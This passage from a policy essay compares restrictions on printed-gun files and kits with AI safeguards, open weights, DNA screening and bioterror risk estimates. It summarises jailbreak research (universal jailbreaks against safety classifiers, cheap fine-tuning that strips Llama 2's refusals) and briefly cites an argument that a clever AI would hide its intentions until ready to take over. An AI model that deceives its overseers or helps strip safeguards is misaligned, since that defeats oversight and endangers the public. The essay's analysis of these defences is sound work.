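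Companies also decide much of what becomes public. OpenAI gave police Livelsberger's logs after he was dead and the case was famous, but it did not report the Canadian user beforehand. According to a Mother Jones article listed in the AI Incident Database, apparently about the same user, OpenAI's automated system had flagged the conversations in June 2025, eight months before the shooting. Because people died, the public learned of OpenAI's decision not to report the user. If the user had harmed nobody, the case would probably never have been counted, and nobody outside the AI companies knows how many similar conversations led to no harm.

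Other factors push the counts up. Reporters put ChatGPT in headlines because the technology is new, while few would now mention that a killer had used Google. As chatbots replace search engines, more attackers will have consulted one, so the number of recorded cases would rise even if chatbots had no effect on violence.

None of these records has a comparison group. The faction of Boko Haram aligned with the Islamic State carried out 20 attacks in 2024 and 92 in 2025, and the 2025 attacks killed 384 people, according to Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning*. The AI use that Juelich documented may have contributed to that rise, but the number of attacks also depends on recruits, money, weapons and the strength of the Nigerian army. To isolate AI's effect, researchers would need to compare the faction with a similar group that fought in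 similar conditions without AI.

Such a comparison may not be possible for a war, but it is feasible for cyberattacks, which happen often enough to count by the week. Researchers could check whether break-ins rose more at organisations with weaknesses that agents exploit easily than at those without them, as Rollins did with cars that lacked immobilizers.

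## What happened when access was restricted

Restrictions offer another way to test whether information matters. If easy access to something increases harm, restricting access should reduce the harm, or at least the number of people who get it. No one has measured an effect from bans on gun files. But after American regulators made gun kits harder to buy, police in many cities found fewer guns built from them.

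### From the 2013 order to New Jersey's ban

The State Department's 2013 order relied on export law. The department treated posting a weapon design on an American website as exporting it, because foreigners could download the file. Defense Distributed sued in 2015. The government settled in 2018 and agreed to let the company publish, but a federal judge declared the deal illegal in 2019, according to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026).

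Before that ruling, in July 2018, New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed unless it stopped publishing files for use by the state's residents. The company took the files off its website by the end of the month, then mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards that autumn. In November the state made it a crime to send anyone in New Jersey a digital model that can program a printer to make a gun or gun part, unless the recipient is a licensed manufacturer.

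Defense Distributed put its files back online in 2020 and still offers them. It now screens out people outside the United States and anyone in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence.

The New Jersey law therefore changed what one company does, but there is little sign that it or the earlier orders reduced copying. In 2013, The Pirate Bay had copies of the Liberator within days. When a court stopped Defense Distributed in 2018, other gun-rights groups posted files on their own site. Schaufelbühl and colleagues found that listings of gun designs rose in 2019, when the company offered no downloads. Its lawyers, Blackman and Flores, write in their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) that "millions of downloads followed" its publications of 2012–2013 and 2018. That figure comes from the company's side and covers all its files, not just those for whole guns.

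A better test would compare how many printed guns police found in New Jersey and in neighbouring states before and after the ban. But police were finding so few in 2018 that the effect of even a completely successful ban would have been hard to detect.

The federal order may have slowed the development of new gun designs, an effect that a count of copies would miss. Designs improved slowly while the order was in force, and fear of prosecution could have kept some American engineers from working on them. The evidence for this is weak, because printers were also expensive in those years. The designer of the FGC-9 lived in Germany, where the law is much stricter, and published the design anyway.

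### When code counts as speech

Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, argue that New Jersey is censoring speech. On 12 February 2026, a three-judge panel of the Third Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, ruled against them in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Krause (2026) wrote the panel's opinion.

The opinion distinguishes coverage from protection. If the First Amendment covers something, the government has to justify restricting it. If the government succeeds, the speech is covered but not protected against that law.

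Earlier courts had interpreted the First Amendment's coverage broadly. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about a professor who wanted to post encryption software online, the Sixth Circuit ruled that the First Amendment protects source code, the human-readable form of a program. The court compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate.

Krause rejected the comparison between code and music because playing or composing music always expresses something, whereas code can make a machine do a job without conveying any idea to anyone. Krause also reasoned that the First Amendment doesn't cover an act just because it could teach somebody something. A bank robbery could show someone how to rob a bank, but the First Amendment doesn't cover robbery. The court therefore held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with "no expressive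 purpose, use, or intent".

A court deciding whether a use of code is expressive has to look at the kind of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it communicates, if anything. On that approach, an engineer who sends a design to a colleague for criticism has a stronger claim than a company that sends it to a customer who only wants to print it.

The court did not decide whether gun files are expressive. It said that the plaintiffs had not explained in their complaint which files the law banned, how people used them or what ideas they conveyed. The trial judge had invited them to add those facts, but they had declined. The title of Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026) somewhat overstates the ruling, since another publisher with a fuller complaint could still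 win. Wilson told Courthouse News that he had to "politely refuse the court's characterization of what we did".

In August 2026 the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Blackman and Flores argue that appeals courts now disagree about when a program's function matters. The Sixth Circuit considers it only when weighing the government's reasons for the law, while in the Third Circuit it can end the case before the government has to give any reasons. They add that a federal court in Florida adopted the Third Circuit's approach within about two weeks and refused temporary relief in a similar case.

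The petition also raises a dispute about where the case belongs. The case began in Texas, and the appeals court there ruled that a judge should not have moved it to New Jersey. The justices could take the case to settle that question without ruling on the one about code.

New Jersey at first chose not to respond to the petition. The justices asked it for a response on 24 September, and it filed one opposing the petition on 25 November, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). As of 2 December, the docket listed no decision on whether to hear the case. Writing for a gun-rights outlet, Edwards (2026) takes the request as a sign of interest in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, but a single justice can make such a request.

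### The fall in kit-built guns

A gun kit contains a nearly finished frame and often the other parts. Many buyers could assemble one in under half an hour. Until August 2022, federal regulators did not treat most kits as firearms, so companies could sell them without a serial number or a background check. A new ATF rule then required both for nearly complete kits. Under the rule, anyone who could pass the check could still buy a kit.

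Polymer80, the largest ghost gun maker, also faced lawsuits and state bans and went out of business in 2024, according to The Daily Record. Everytown reports that police recoveries of its guns fell by 43% between 2022 and 2024. The Trace (2024), a news site that covers gun violence, reports that between 2017 and 2021 Polymer80 made more than 88% of the crime-scene ghost guns whose maker investigators could identify.

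Recoveries of printed guns rose over the same years. This suggests that restrictions worked better on kits than on files, but other changes make the comparison less reliable. Police were recovering fewer crime guns overall, and murder was falling across the country after rising during the pandemic. The fall in one company's guns could also mean that criminals had switched to another company's kits or had begun printing guns.

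California's figures help to separate these explanations because they cover all ghost guns, including printed ones. Police there recovered nearly 11,000 in 2021 and over 23% fewer in 2023. Recoveries of ordinary guns with serial numbers had stayed fairly stable since 2019. If the general decline in crime explained the whole drop, recoveries of ordinary guns should have fallen too. They should have risen if everyone who would have bought a kit had bought or stolen an ordinary gun instead. But California also passed strict laws of its own, so the drop can't be attributed to the federal rule alone.

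Other cities also reported falls. Across the ten for which The Trace gives counts for both 2022 and 2023, ghost-gun recoveries fell about 18%, from 2,885 to 2,363. The figures for seven of these cities come from a court filing by cities that wanted the Supreme Court to uphold the rule, so they may not be typical.

Nationally, police recoveries of ghost guns grew by 41% in 2022 but by only 1% in 2023, the first full year of the rule. Smoking Gun's *New ATF Data Shows Surge in Ghost Guns, Switches and Silencers* reports that police recovered 44% more ghost guns in those two years than in the previous five combined. Kits sold before the rule stayed in circulation, and police were still getting better at identifying ghost guns, so a fall in sales could take years to appear in the recovery totals.

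The Washington Examiner's *Why law enforcement fears new ‘ghost gun’ bans won’t stop the surge* quotes the opposite view, that such laws do little to stop criminals. The laws have not stopped everyone. The Trace (2025) checked 12 online retailers known for kits and found at least four still selling them. Defense Distributed switched to selling a desktop machine that turns a block of metal into a finished frame. In July 2026, New Jersey sued a Pennsylvania man it accused of being one of the largest suppliers of ghost-gun products, according to Law360's *New Jersey AG Targets Pa. Ghost Gun Kit Seller*.

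The restrictions probably reduced the number of ghost guns criminals had. The evidence that they reduced shootings is much weaker, because a criminal who can't get a ghost gun may already own another gun.

The fall counts against a common form of the argument from availability. Kit buyers still had other ways to get a gun, and gun files were free, yet background checks and serial numbers seem to have put many of them off. David Pucino, a lawyer at the gun-control group Giffords, told The Trace that hobbyists would have kept buying kits with serial numbers, so the collapse in sales suggests that many customers wanted to avoid the checks. Few of them seem to have switched to printing guns, at least at first. So small differences in convenience can matter even when a determined person has alternatives.

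Restricting files is harder than restricting gun frames because anyone who has a file can give copies to a thousand people. Polymer80, by contrast, had to make and ship another frame for each customer, so regulators could reduce the supply by acting against one firm.

### The Texas ruling

The restriction on kits may now weaken. On 17 August 2026 Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, held that the ATF's rule violates the Second Amendment and, because it is too vague, the Fifth, according to Reuters' *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026).

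The Supreme Court had upheld the same rule by seven votes to two in March 2025. The two rulings don't directly conflict, because the justices decided only that Congress had given the ATF the power to regulate some kits, not whether using that power violated the Constitution.

O'Connor objected that the rule is vague about when a piece of metal or plastic becomes a firearm. The ATF weighs eight factors, including the time, tools and skill needed to finish the part, and O'Connor found that this leaves people guessing about what the law allows. On the Second Amendment, the government had cited colonial laws on testing gun barrels and storing gunpowder as precedents. O'Connor replied that those laws were meant to prevent accidents, whereas the ATF's rule is meant to help police trace guns and to keep guns from people barred from owning them.

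The order protects only Defense Distributed and members of the Second Amendment Foundation, including people who join the foundation later. If kit sales recover and police start finding more kit-built guns, that would strengthen the case that the rule caused the earlier fall.

### Blocking guns at the printer

Some states have targeted 3D printers, which, like kits, are objects that companies have to sell. With its 2026 budget, New York adopted a measure that requires printers sold in the state to have blocking technology. The software is meant to check each design before printing and refuse any it identifies as a gun or an illegal gun part.

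The California Assembly passed a similar bill, AB 2047, in 2026. As introduced, it would require the state's justice department to set standards for detection software and publish a list of approved printers. It would also bar shops from selling unlisted models from 2029 and make it a crime to disable the software to make a gun.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, opposes these laws. Its main practical objection is that software can't reliably recognise a gun part from its shape. Many parts are simple tubes, blocks and springs that resemble parts of harmless objects, and a designer can alter a file until the software no longer recognises it. A strict filter would therefore block plumbing fittings and toys, and loosening it would let gun parts through. Many printers also run open-source software that owners can replace.

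The EFF also argues that the laws would harm people who aren't printing guns. Manufacturers could use the requirement to lock customers into their own software, and checking designs against a central database could expose private work. Once every printer has blocking software, companies and governments could ask for other designs to be blocked, such as spare parts that compete with the manufacturer's own.

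Supporters of blocking reply that photocopiers have blocked the copying of banknotes for decades, but this works because central banks print a pattern on their notes for the machines to detect, and gun designers have every reason not to include one. A better reply is that blocking can help even if it stops only beginners. Some makers have been young teenagers, and a beginner with a cheap printer may give up when it blocks a file. Many of the printers police have found came from a single budget range, so a few manufacturers could affect a large share of future cases.

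The result for kits gives that reply some support, because a modest obstacle seems to have deterred many buyers. But kit buyers could not download a way around the background check, whereas if one person publishes a modified file that passes the filter, everyone else can use it. The laws are too new to have produced results, and they do not cover the millions of printers already sold.

### Refusals and filters on AI models

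AI developers restrict access in ways that resemble each of these measures. When a company runs a model on its own computers, it can train the model to refuse dangerous requests and use separate filters to check what users ask and what the model answers. It can also improve the filters after someone gets past them, which no one can do with a downloaded file.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test of filters meant mainly to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Of 10,000 prompts designed to trick the model, 86% worked without the filters and 4.4% worked with them. Refusals of ordinary requests rose only slightly, but the cost of running the model rose by about a quarter.

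Anthropic then invited the public to try to get past the filters. In February 2025, 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on the challenge, and four got through all eight levels. One of the four had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on almost any question. The filters stopped nearly everyone, but a few skilled people got past them and could have told others how.

Britain's AI Security Institute reported a similar pattern in December 2025. Its experts had found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, but finding them was getting harder. They needed about ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to get past those of a model released six months later.

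Seven hours of expert work is a serious obstacle for a novice but a small one for a state or a criminal business. The test of ten chatbots showed that protection also varies between companies. An attacker can choose the least protected chatbot or use an open model, as some hackers did in autumn 2026.

### Removing dangerous material from training data

Refusals are easy to remove once people can download a model. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed most of the refusals from the largest version of Llama 2 by retraining it for less than $200. This works because the model still contains the information it was trained to withhold.

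For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained models from scratch on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. These models did far worse than unfiltered ones on questions about that material, but roughly as well on everything else. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the models on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training.

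This is the most encouraging result for open-weight models, but it has two important limits. The models had only about seven billion parameters, and a larger model might infer some of what the filter removed. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information if it was supplied in the prompt. An attacker could connect one to a search engine and have it explain public documents, which is the use that people consider harmless when they argue that the information is already available.

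Filtering training data can be less effective in specialised models. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA instead of text, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. James Black and colleagues (2025) retrained it on a small collection of human viruses and recovered some of the missing ability. The data they needed were public, so the filter made misuse harder without preventing it.

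### Withholding the weights

A developer can prevent outsiders from retraining its model by never releasing the weights, but only as long as nobody leaks or steals them. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. As with the Liberator's files, nobody could recall the copies.

Larger developers have since kept their best weights secret, as far as anyone knows. But withholding one model does not stop others from building an equivalent. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best models of any kind. The gap varies by task and may be longer for skills that matter to attackers. In the simulated attack described earlier, the open-weight Kimi K3 completed far fewer steps than the best American models.

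Withholding weights therefore mostly delays access to a capability. A delay of a few months can be valuable if defenders use it to fix software, as the firms with early access to Claude Mythos Preview did, but it is much less valuable when no fix exists.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A would-be attacker who gets biological advice from an AI model still needs materials, and many companies that make DNA to order compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and verify who the customer is. This screening is the closest AI-related counterpart to the rule on gun kits, because it controls a physical product rather than information.

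Restricting access to dangerous DNA has often worked badly. In 2024 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported ordering lightly disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, with the FBI's approval. Thirty-six of the companies shipped them. The fragments were harmless by themselves, and a company might reasonably have trusted this customer, but the result suggests most suppliers would not have noticed a problem.

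AI can also make dangerous sequences harder to recognise. Researchers led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz at Microsoft used AI tools to redesign known toxins and found that screening software missed many of the new versions. They told the software's makers, who improved it before the team published its results in *Science* in 2025. The updated software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so it is unknown how many would have been toxic.

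The team published its main findings but gave the most sensitive details to a non-profit that releases them only to researchers it has vetted. This kind of managed access suits information that a few hundred specialists need, but it would not work for a textbook or for a gun file that hobbyists already share.

### Whether model weights are speech

If an American government banned the release of some model weights, a developer could challenge the ban with the same argument Defense Distributed used. The Third Circuit's ruling helps both sides. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) says the ruling improved technology companies' chances of First Amendment protection for their code, but the outcome will depend on how expressive judges find the code.

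Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, argued in Lawfare in 2024 that the First Amendment gives no general right to distribute AI model weights. Weights are long lists of numbers that training produces and a computer runs. No person writes them as a message, and hardly anyone can learn much by reading them. Under the Third Circuit's approach, most downloads of weights look like delivering a working machine.

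People who think that weights are speech reply that researchers publish them so that colleagues can examine and modify a model, which is a way of exchanging scientific ideas. They also argue that even someone who never looks at the weights may use the model to write or learn, and that restricting a tool for making speech can restrict speech. The Supreme Court accepted a version of that principle in 1983, when it struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink.

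The first reply is strong for a researcher who shares a model with other researchers, but weaker for a company that releases one mainly for customers to run. Without a limit, the second would also cover laptops and electricity, which governments regulate even though people use them to make speech. A law that targeted models for the opinions they produce would be much easier to challenge than one that targeted their ability to help make weapons.

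A separate dispute is whether the model's answers are speech. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment generally protects them, partly because users have a right to receive information. A court could agree and still allow limits on distributing the weights, or it could disagree and still reject those limits.

Even if a court decided that model weights were speech, it could still uphold a ban on publishing them. In 2001 the Second Circuit accepted that the code for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld the law against distributing it, because the law was aimed at what the code did. A government defending a ban on weights would probably have to show that the ban served an important purpose without restricting much more speech than necessary. A developer could then argue that the same information, or a similar model,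 was already public, and the judge would have to consider how much harm the ban would still prevent.

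## Where the comparison between gun files and AI holds and where it fails

AI resembles gun files more closely in some uses than in others, and the amount of harm a ban on model weights would prevent depends partly on how close the resemblance is. A model that explains how to build a bomb is quite like a gun file, while an agent that breaks into a company's network is much less like one.

The table compares gun files with their closest AI counterpart, an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. "Holds" means the record of gun files since 2013 is a fair guide to that use of AI. "Fails" means AI could do much more harm than the gun record suggests.

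| Feature | Bombs | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching and correcting mistakes | Partly holds | Fails | Fails |
| Materials as a bottleneck | Holds | Holds for now | Fails |
| Easy substitutes for the attacker | Holds | Fails for epidemics | Partly holds |
| Largest harm from one success | Holds | Fails | Uncertain |
| Speed of improvement | Partly holds | Fails | Fails |
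| Undoing a release | Holds | Holds, and matters most here | Holds, but old models lose value |
| Monitoring use | Holds | Holds | Holds |

### Teaching and materials

A gun file can't help someone whose print has failed, so beginners turned to online forums. An AI model is more like the file and the forum combined, with expert help available at any hour.

Defense Distributed has tried to combine gun files and AI. In September 2023 it released GatGPT, a chatbot trained on firearms data without the usual safety filters, which it promoted as a "Digital Second Amendment" tool, according to OECD's *Defense Distributed Launches 'GatGPT', an Unfiltered Firearms-Focused AI Chatbot* (2023). Cody Wilson argued that his chatbot had an opening because mainstream ones tended not to discuss guns. But The Reload, a publication about guns, reported that GatGPT had accuracy problems like those of other chatbots,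 so it may be less useful than a good gun file.

AI tutoring makes the least difference for bombs. It can explain why a device might have failed, but the builder still has to test the next one without attracting attention. Help with diagnosing failures matters much more in biology, where a small error can spoil weeks of work, although the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found at most a modest benefit. In cyberattacks, an AI agent can go beyond tutoring and do the work itself.

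Materials for bombs and biological weapons are scarce, much as ammunition is for a European with a printed gun, and in this respect the gun record is reassuring. But getting materials depends partly on knowledge. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research group GovAI, names three barriers that AI could lower for someone trying to start an epidemic: finding a suitable virus, learning the laboratory skills, and planning the operation, which includes getting past DNA suppliers' checks. Scarce materials will hold attackers back for longer if those checks can stop even a well-advised attacker, but the test orders described earlier suggest that many of the checks would not.

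Cyberattacks need no scarce materials, so this part of the gun comparison gives no reassurance about them.

### Substitutes and the largest possible harm

Gun files added little harm in the United States partly because Americans could already buy guns. Similarly, better bomb instructions add less harm than they would if attackers had no other way to kill a dozen people. The New Orleans attacker's bombs did not go off, but he killed 14 people with a truck.

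No such substitute exists for a contagious virus, because nothing sold in a shop would let one person kill a million people. If a model made an epidemic feasible for someone with that aim, they couldn't have caused nearly all of the resulting harm without it. Few people have that aim, and for other attackers a biological weapon is slower and less reliable than a knife or a car.

Hackers have substitutes, such as buying attack software, hiring somebody or using another model. These take time or money, though, and the rise in attacks in autumn 2026 suggests that cheaper and faster methods led to attacks that would not otherwise have happened.

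The difference in scale is even larger. Breivik shot 69 people and McVeigh's bomb killed 168, and a printed gun or a chatbot's advice probably would not have made either death toll more than a few times higher. Righetti's range for deaths in an epidemic started on purpose is 100,000 to 10 million. The harm from the worst cyberattack is harder to estimate. Most cyberattacks cause financial losses rather than deaths, but one that shut down hospitals or power supplies for a long time could kill people.

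### How fast each technology improves

It took seven years to get from the Liberator to the FGC-9, but AI models are improving much faster. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. The center's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall abilities were similar to those of a closed model from December 2025, and its hacking abilities to those of one from February 2026. It therefore trailed closed models by about six months overall and only four in hacking.

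Z.ai announced the next version, GLM-5.3, less than two months later. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company had let the model practise on hacking tasks in controlled environments. Such practice is a large part of why models improve so quickly at hacking, because a model can attempt a task thousands of times and find out at once whether it worked. Nobody can train a model that way on growing a virus, because each attempt takes weeks.

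Finding known flaws is easier than breaking into a defended network, and Kimi K3 was still well behind the best American models in the simulated attack described earlier. So the four-month figure isn't a reliable estimate of the delay for every kind of hacking. But even a year would be short by the standards of gun designs, and it would leave researchers little time to measure one model's effects before a better one replaced it.

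For bombs the speed matters less. The chemistry is old, and a cleverer model doesn't make the ingredients easier to buy.

### Releases that nobody can undo

The comparison with gun files is nearly exact on the loss of control after release, and supporters of open models accept this. Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft, Meta, IBM and other companies signed that July, concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace.

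Some people would regulate open models like firearms. Lee (2025), in *Should We Treat Open-Source AI Like Digital Firearms?*, a draft declaration by a South Korean student, points out that authorities can track, license and take back a gun but not a model. This contrast applies to physical guns but not to gun files, which are as hard to recall as models.

How long an irreversible release stays dangerous depends on how quickly defences improve. Software makers keep fixing flaws, so a hacking model from 2026 will probably be less useful to an attacker in 2030. Human bodies can't be updated in the same way, so advice that helps somebody make a virus will stay useful until vaccines, screening or other defences catch up. A mistaken release would therefore matter most in biology.

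Closed models are different because a government can cut off access to them, which it can't do with a model that people have already downloaded. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to cut off its most advanced models, and Fable was not openly accessible for 20 days, according to Open Source Defense's *OSD 384*, a newsletter by gun-rights writers who considered this an outrage.

### Who can see what users are doing

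Nobody can see what a person prints at home or asks a model running on their own computer. A company that hosts a model, however, can keep records and act on them. Anthropic has described disrupting an espionage campaign that used its models, and says it has since improved its detection of large attacks spread over many accounts. Such monitoring can still fail, as OpenAI's handling of the Canadian shooter's messages showed.

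Z.ai built some monitoring into GLM-5.3, including systems to screen risky requests. Critics told the Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen that such protections become harder to enforce once people can download and alter the model. A gun file can be printed on a €200 printer, but GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, which makes it much too big for an ordinary laptop. Many users will therefore rent computers from companies that could still, in principle, notice abuse.

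Monitoring users also has drawbacks. Tuccille (2026), in *Politicians Consider Soviet-Style Controls on 3D Printers*, compares the proposed printer laws with the Soviet Union's control of photocopiers, which eventually broke down because so many people defied it. The comparison overstates what New York and California are doing, since neither is trying to stop people from criticising the government. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's worry that monitoring could expose private work is more realistic, and it applies to chatbots as well as printers.

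### The case that few people want to attack

In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander makes a good argument for tolerating open models even if they do harm. He expects criminals to use them to hack people, and he suspects that open weights won't last.

Alexander's argument is mainly about politics. People resist precautions before a disaster and demand them afterwards, so campaigners should save their efforts for dangers where waiting for a first, small disaster would be too late. Alexander thinks an AI takeover is one of these, because a clever AI would hide its intentions until it was ready. Hacking is not one of them, because some companies would lose billions of dollars first, and governments would act long before the internet collapsed.

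Bioterrorism is the hard case, and here Alexander relies on the incompetence of bioterrorists. The median attack by a non-state group on Wikipedia's list killed no one. Several classic agents, such as anthrax and ricin, don't scale up well. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so the first sign of trouble might be an anthrax letter campaign that kills two people instead of one. Governments would then panic and ban open models.

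Critics of the hackathon by Gopal and colleagues made a simpler form of this argument in 2023. They said that easier ways to hurt people are already well known, and that such attacks don't happen every day because hardly anybody wants to commit them. They also said that a detailed laboratory protocol is useless to an average person, and that someone who can follow it doesn't need a chatbot.

The study's defenders replied that most terrorists are neither competent nor creative, so a model that organised public knowledge for them could help a lot. One of the researchers added that a few hours with an uncensored model might convince somebody that a biological attack was feasible, in which case the model would increase the number of attackers.

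The critics' point about protocols also leaves out people whose skills fall between an average person's and a virologist's, such as chemistry graduates. There are millions of science graduates, and coaching could make the most difference for them.

Alexander's forecast also has a weakness. Anthrax doesn't spread from person to person, so doubling an attacker's effectiveness might well mean two deaths instead of one. With a contagious virus, it is more likely to mean doubling the chance of an epidemic. Righetti estimates about a 20% chance that a released virus starts an epidemic, in which case the first release would itself be the catastrophe. Otherwise the release would serve as a warning, but only if someone noticed it, and nobody noticed Aum's biological attacks for years.

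Alexander acknowledges a related objection, that bioterrorism is so rare and AI improves so fast that nobody may attempt an attack during the short period when the models are only slightly dangerous. He replies that easier attacks would also be more frequent, and that hacking would alarm people anyway. The second reply is plausible after the autumn of 2026. Under the first, more frequent attempts would provide more warnings but could also kill millions of people.

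A ban after the first attack would also leave every earlier model in circulation. Alexander notes that people with an open model can use it but can't become a leading AI laboratory, so a ban would still hold the danger at roughly the level of the last release, which helps only if that level is tolerable.

### The 100,000-deaths estimate

The opposing view is that rare catastrophes outweigh everything else, even if very few people want to cause one. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes the boldest estimate in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025). He considered open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, which is roughly Anthropic's lower threshold, and estimated that releasing them would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation.

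Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths a year is "in expectation", meaning an average over all possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each is. The actual number of deaths would be close to zero in almost every year and in the tens of millions in a very bad one.

He gives two main inputs. COVID-19 killed around 30 million people, and he thinks the models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like it by "somewhat more than 0.1%". Multiplying them gives

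30,000,000 × 0.001 = 30,000 deaths a year

which is less than a third of 100,000. To reach the headline figure, the added chance has to be about 0.33% a year, or the average pandemic has to be about three times as deadly as COVID-19. Greenblatt says that much of the risk comes from extreme outcomes, including a wave of imitators after a first well-publicised attack, and these may account for the difference. He doesn't show the sum, though, so it is safer to read the estimate as "tens of thousands, perhaps more".

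The record so far is too short to settle the question, because if the true rate were 0.33% a year, there would be about a 96% chance of 13 years without such a pandemic.

Greenblatt's figure is also relative to a world where nobody releases an open model this capable and the closed models have good safeguards. If the closed models are easy to trick, or a foreign company releases an equivalent anyway, one more release adds much less risk. He also assumes today's weak screening of DNA orders, and thinks much better screening could remove most of the risk at this level of ability. Filtering virology out of the training data might cut the risk by a factor of two or three.

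The most uncertain input is the number of at least slightly competent people who would try. One reader brought up a contest in which the security expert Bruce Schneier collected ideas for cheap, devastating terrorist attacks. Terrorists have used almost none of the many ideas it produced, which suggests that very few terrorists want to do as much damage as possible. Greenblatt agreed that this lowers the risk a lot. But his estimate assumes only a handful of attempts, and he didn't think anyone could be confident that there would be fewer. Another reader thought 0.1% was too low.

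### A check on the estimate

Righetti's report examines the same question more carefully, considering only individuals and very small groups. It multiplies six numbers: the number of people of each type, the share who could make a virus, the share who would get past the authorities, the share who would try in a given year, how often a release would become an epidemic, and how many people would die.

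In the model's main scenario, AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus like influenza from 1% to 11%, or from 89,000 people to 981,000. It also helps attackers plan. Six experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model and supplied their own numbers.

| Scenario | Yearly chance of an epidemic | Deaths a year, middle estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti, without the new AI abilities | 0.15% | 2,000 |
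| Righetti, AI coaches laboratory work and planning | 1.05% | 14,000 |
| Righetti, AI also helps find new viruses | 1.3% | 52,000 |
| Reviewers, without the new AI abilities | 0.1% | 2,000 |
| Reviewers, AI coaches laboratory work and planning | 0.6% | 8,000 |

Righetti's estimate of 14,000 deaths a year is the middle result of many simulations, while Greenblatt's 100,000 is an average. Righetti's 90% range runs from 1,200 to 305,000, and a few terrible results pull the average far above the middle. If the results follow a log-normal distribution, a typical skewed one, that range implies an average of roughly 60,000 to 80,000 deaths a year. The two averages are therefore fairly close, though both could be wrong for the same reasons.

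Righetti's model already accounts for how few people want to carry out an attack. It assumes that about one capable science graduate in 17 million would try in a given year, even with AI's help, which works out to about one attack every twenty years. Righetti and Alexander therefore disagree less about how many people are malicious than about what happens when one of them succeeds.

The 20% chance of an epidemic depends partly on whether any virus already described in public could start one. Righetti found that experts and forecasters split into two camps on this question, with few in the middle. Some critics of the campaign against open models think an amateur could not make any such virus, and conclude that governments should restrict the specialised AI tools that could design a new one and leave chatbots alone. If they are right, most of the deaths in the second row of the table should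 be removed, but those in the third row should stay.

The size of the epidemic matters just as much. Righetti compared several ways of estimating the average toll, and most gave between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people reduced this to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. So a large part of the estimate comes from epidemics larger than any in living memory.

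A larger survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, points in the same direction. Its 46 experts gave a median yearly chance of 0.3% for a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The agreement adds some support, but all these people are reasoning from much the same thin evidence. The main scenario is also still hypothetical, since the laboratory trial with novices found no such rise in success.

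Greenblatt calls such a release "a large tax in blood" and would not campaign for it. If each life is valued at $1 million to $10 million, the yearly cost would be $100 billion to $1 trillion, more than he thinks the ordinary benefits are worth. But he also advises people worried about an AI takeover not to campaign against release. He puts the chance of a takeover at about 30% and thinks open models reduce it by helping outside safety researchers and showing the public what AI can do. Alexander gives them much the same advice, though he is far less worried about bioterrorism.

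The benefit to safety research is the weaker half of Greenblatt's comparison of benefits and harms. A reader objected that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and mostly worked with small ones, which are less dangerous. Greenblatt granted that the benefit might be close to zero. He also thinks open release is probably bad once models can speed up the development of new biological weapons. Anthropic already found it much less clear whether Mythos 5 had reached that point than it had been for earlier models, and open models are only months behind.

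### Defending both freedoms, or regulating both

Some gun-rights writers accept that AI is dangerous but still want it to be freely available. Open Source Defense argues that the Second Amendment, which protects the right to bear arms, suits AI better than the First because it rests on the assumption that dangerous technology should be spread widely and that good uses will counter the bad ones. The newsletter gives the example of the internet, which governments left largely alone and which, it argues, has done far more good than harm. Many people in the printed-gun movement would agree. According to GNET, they believe that bearing arms is a universal human right and a safeguard against tyranny.

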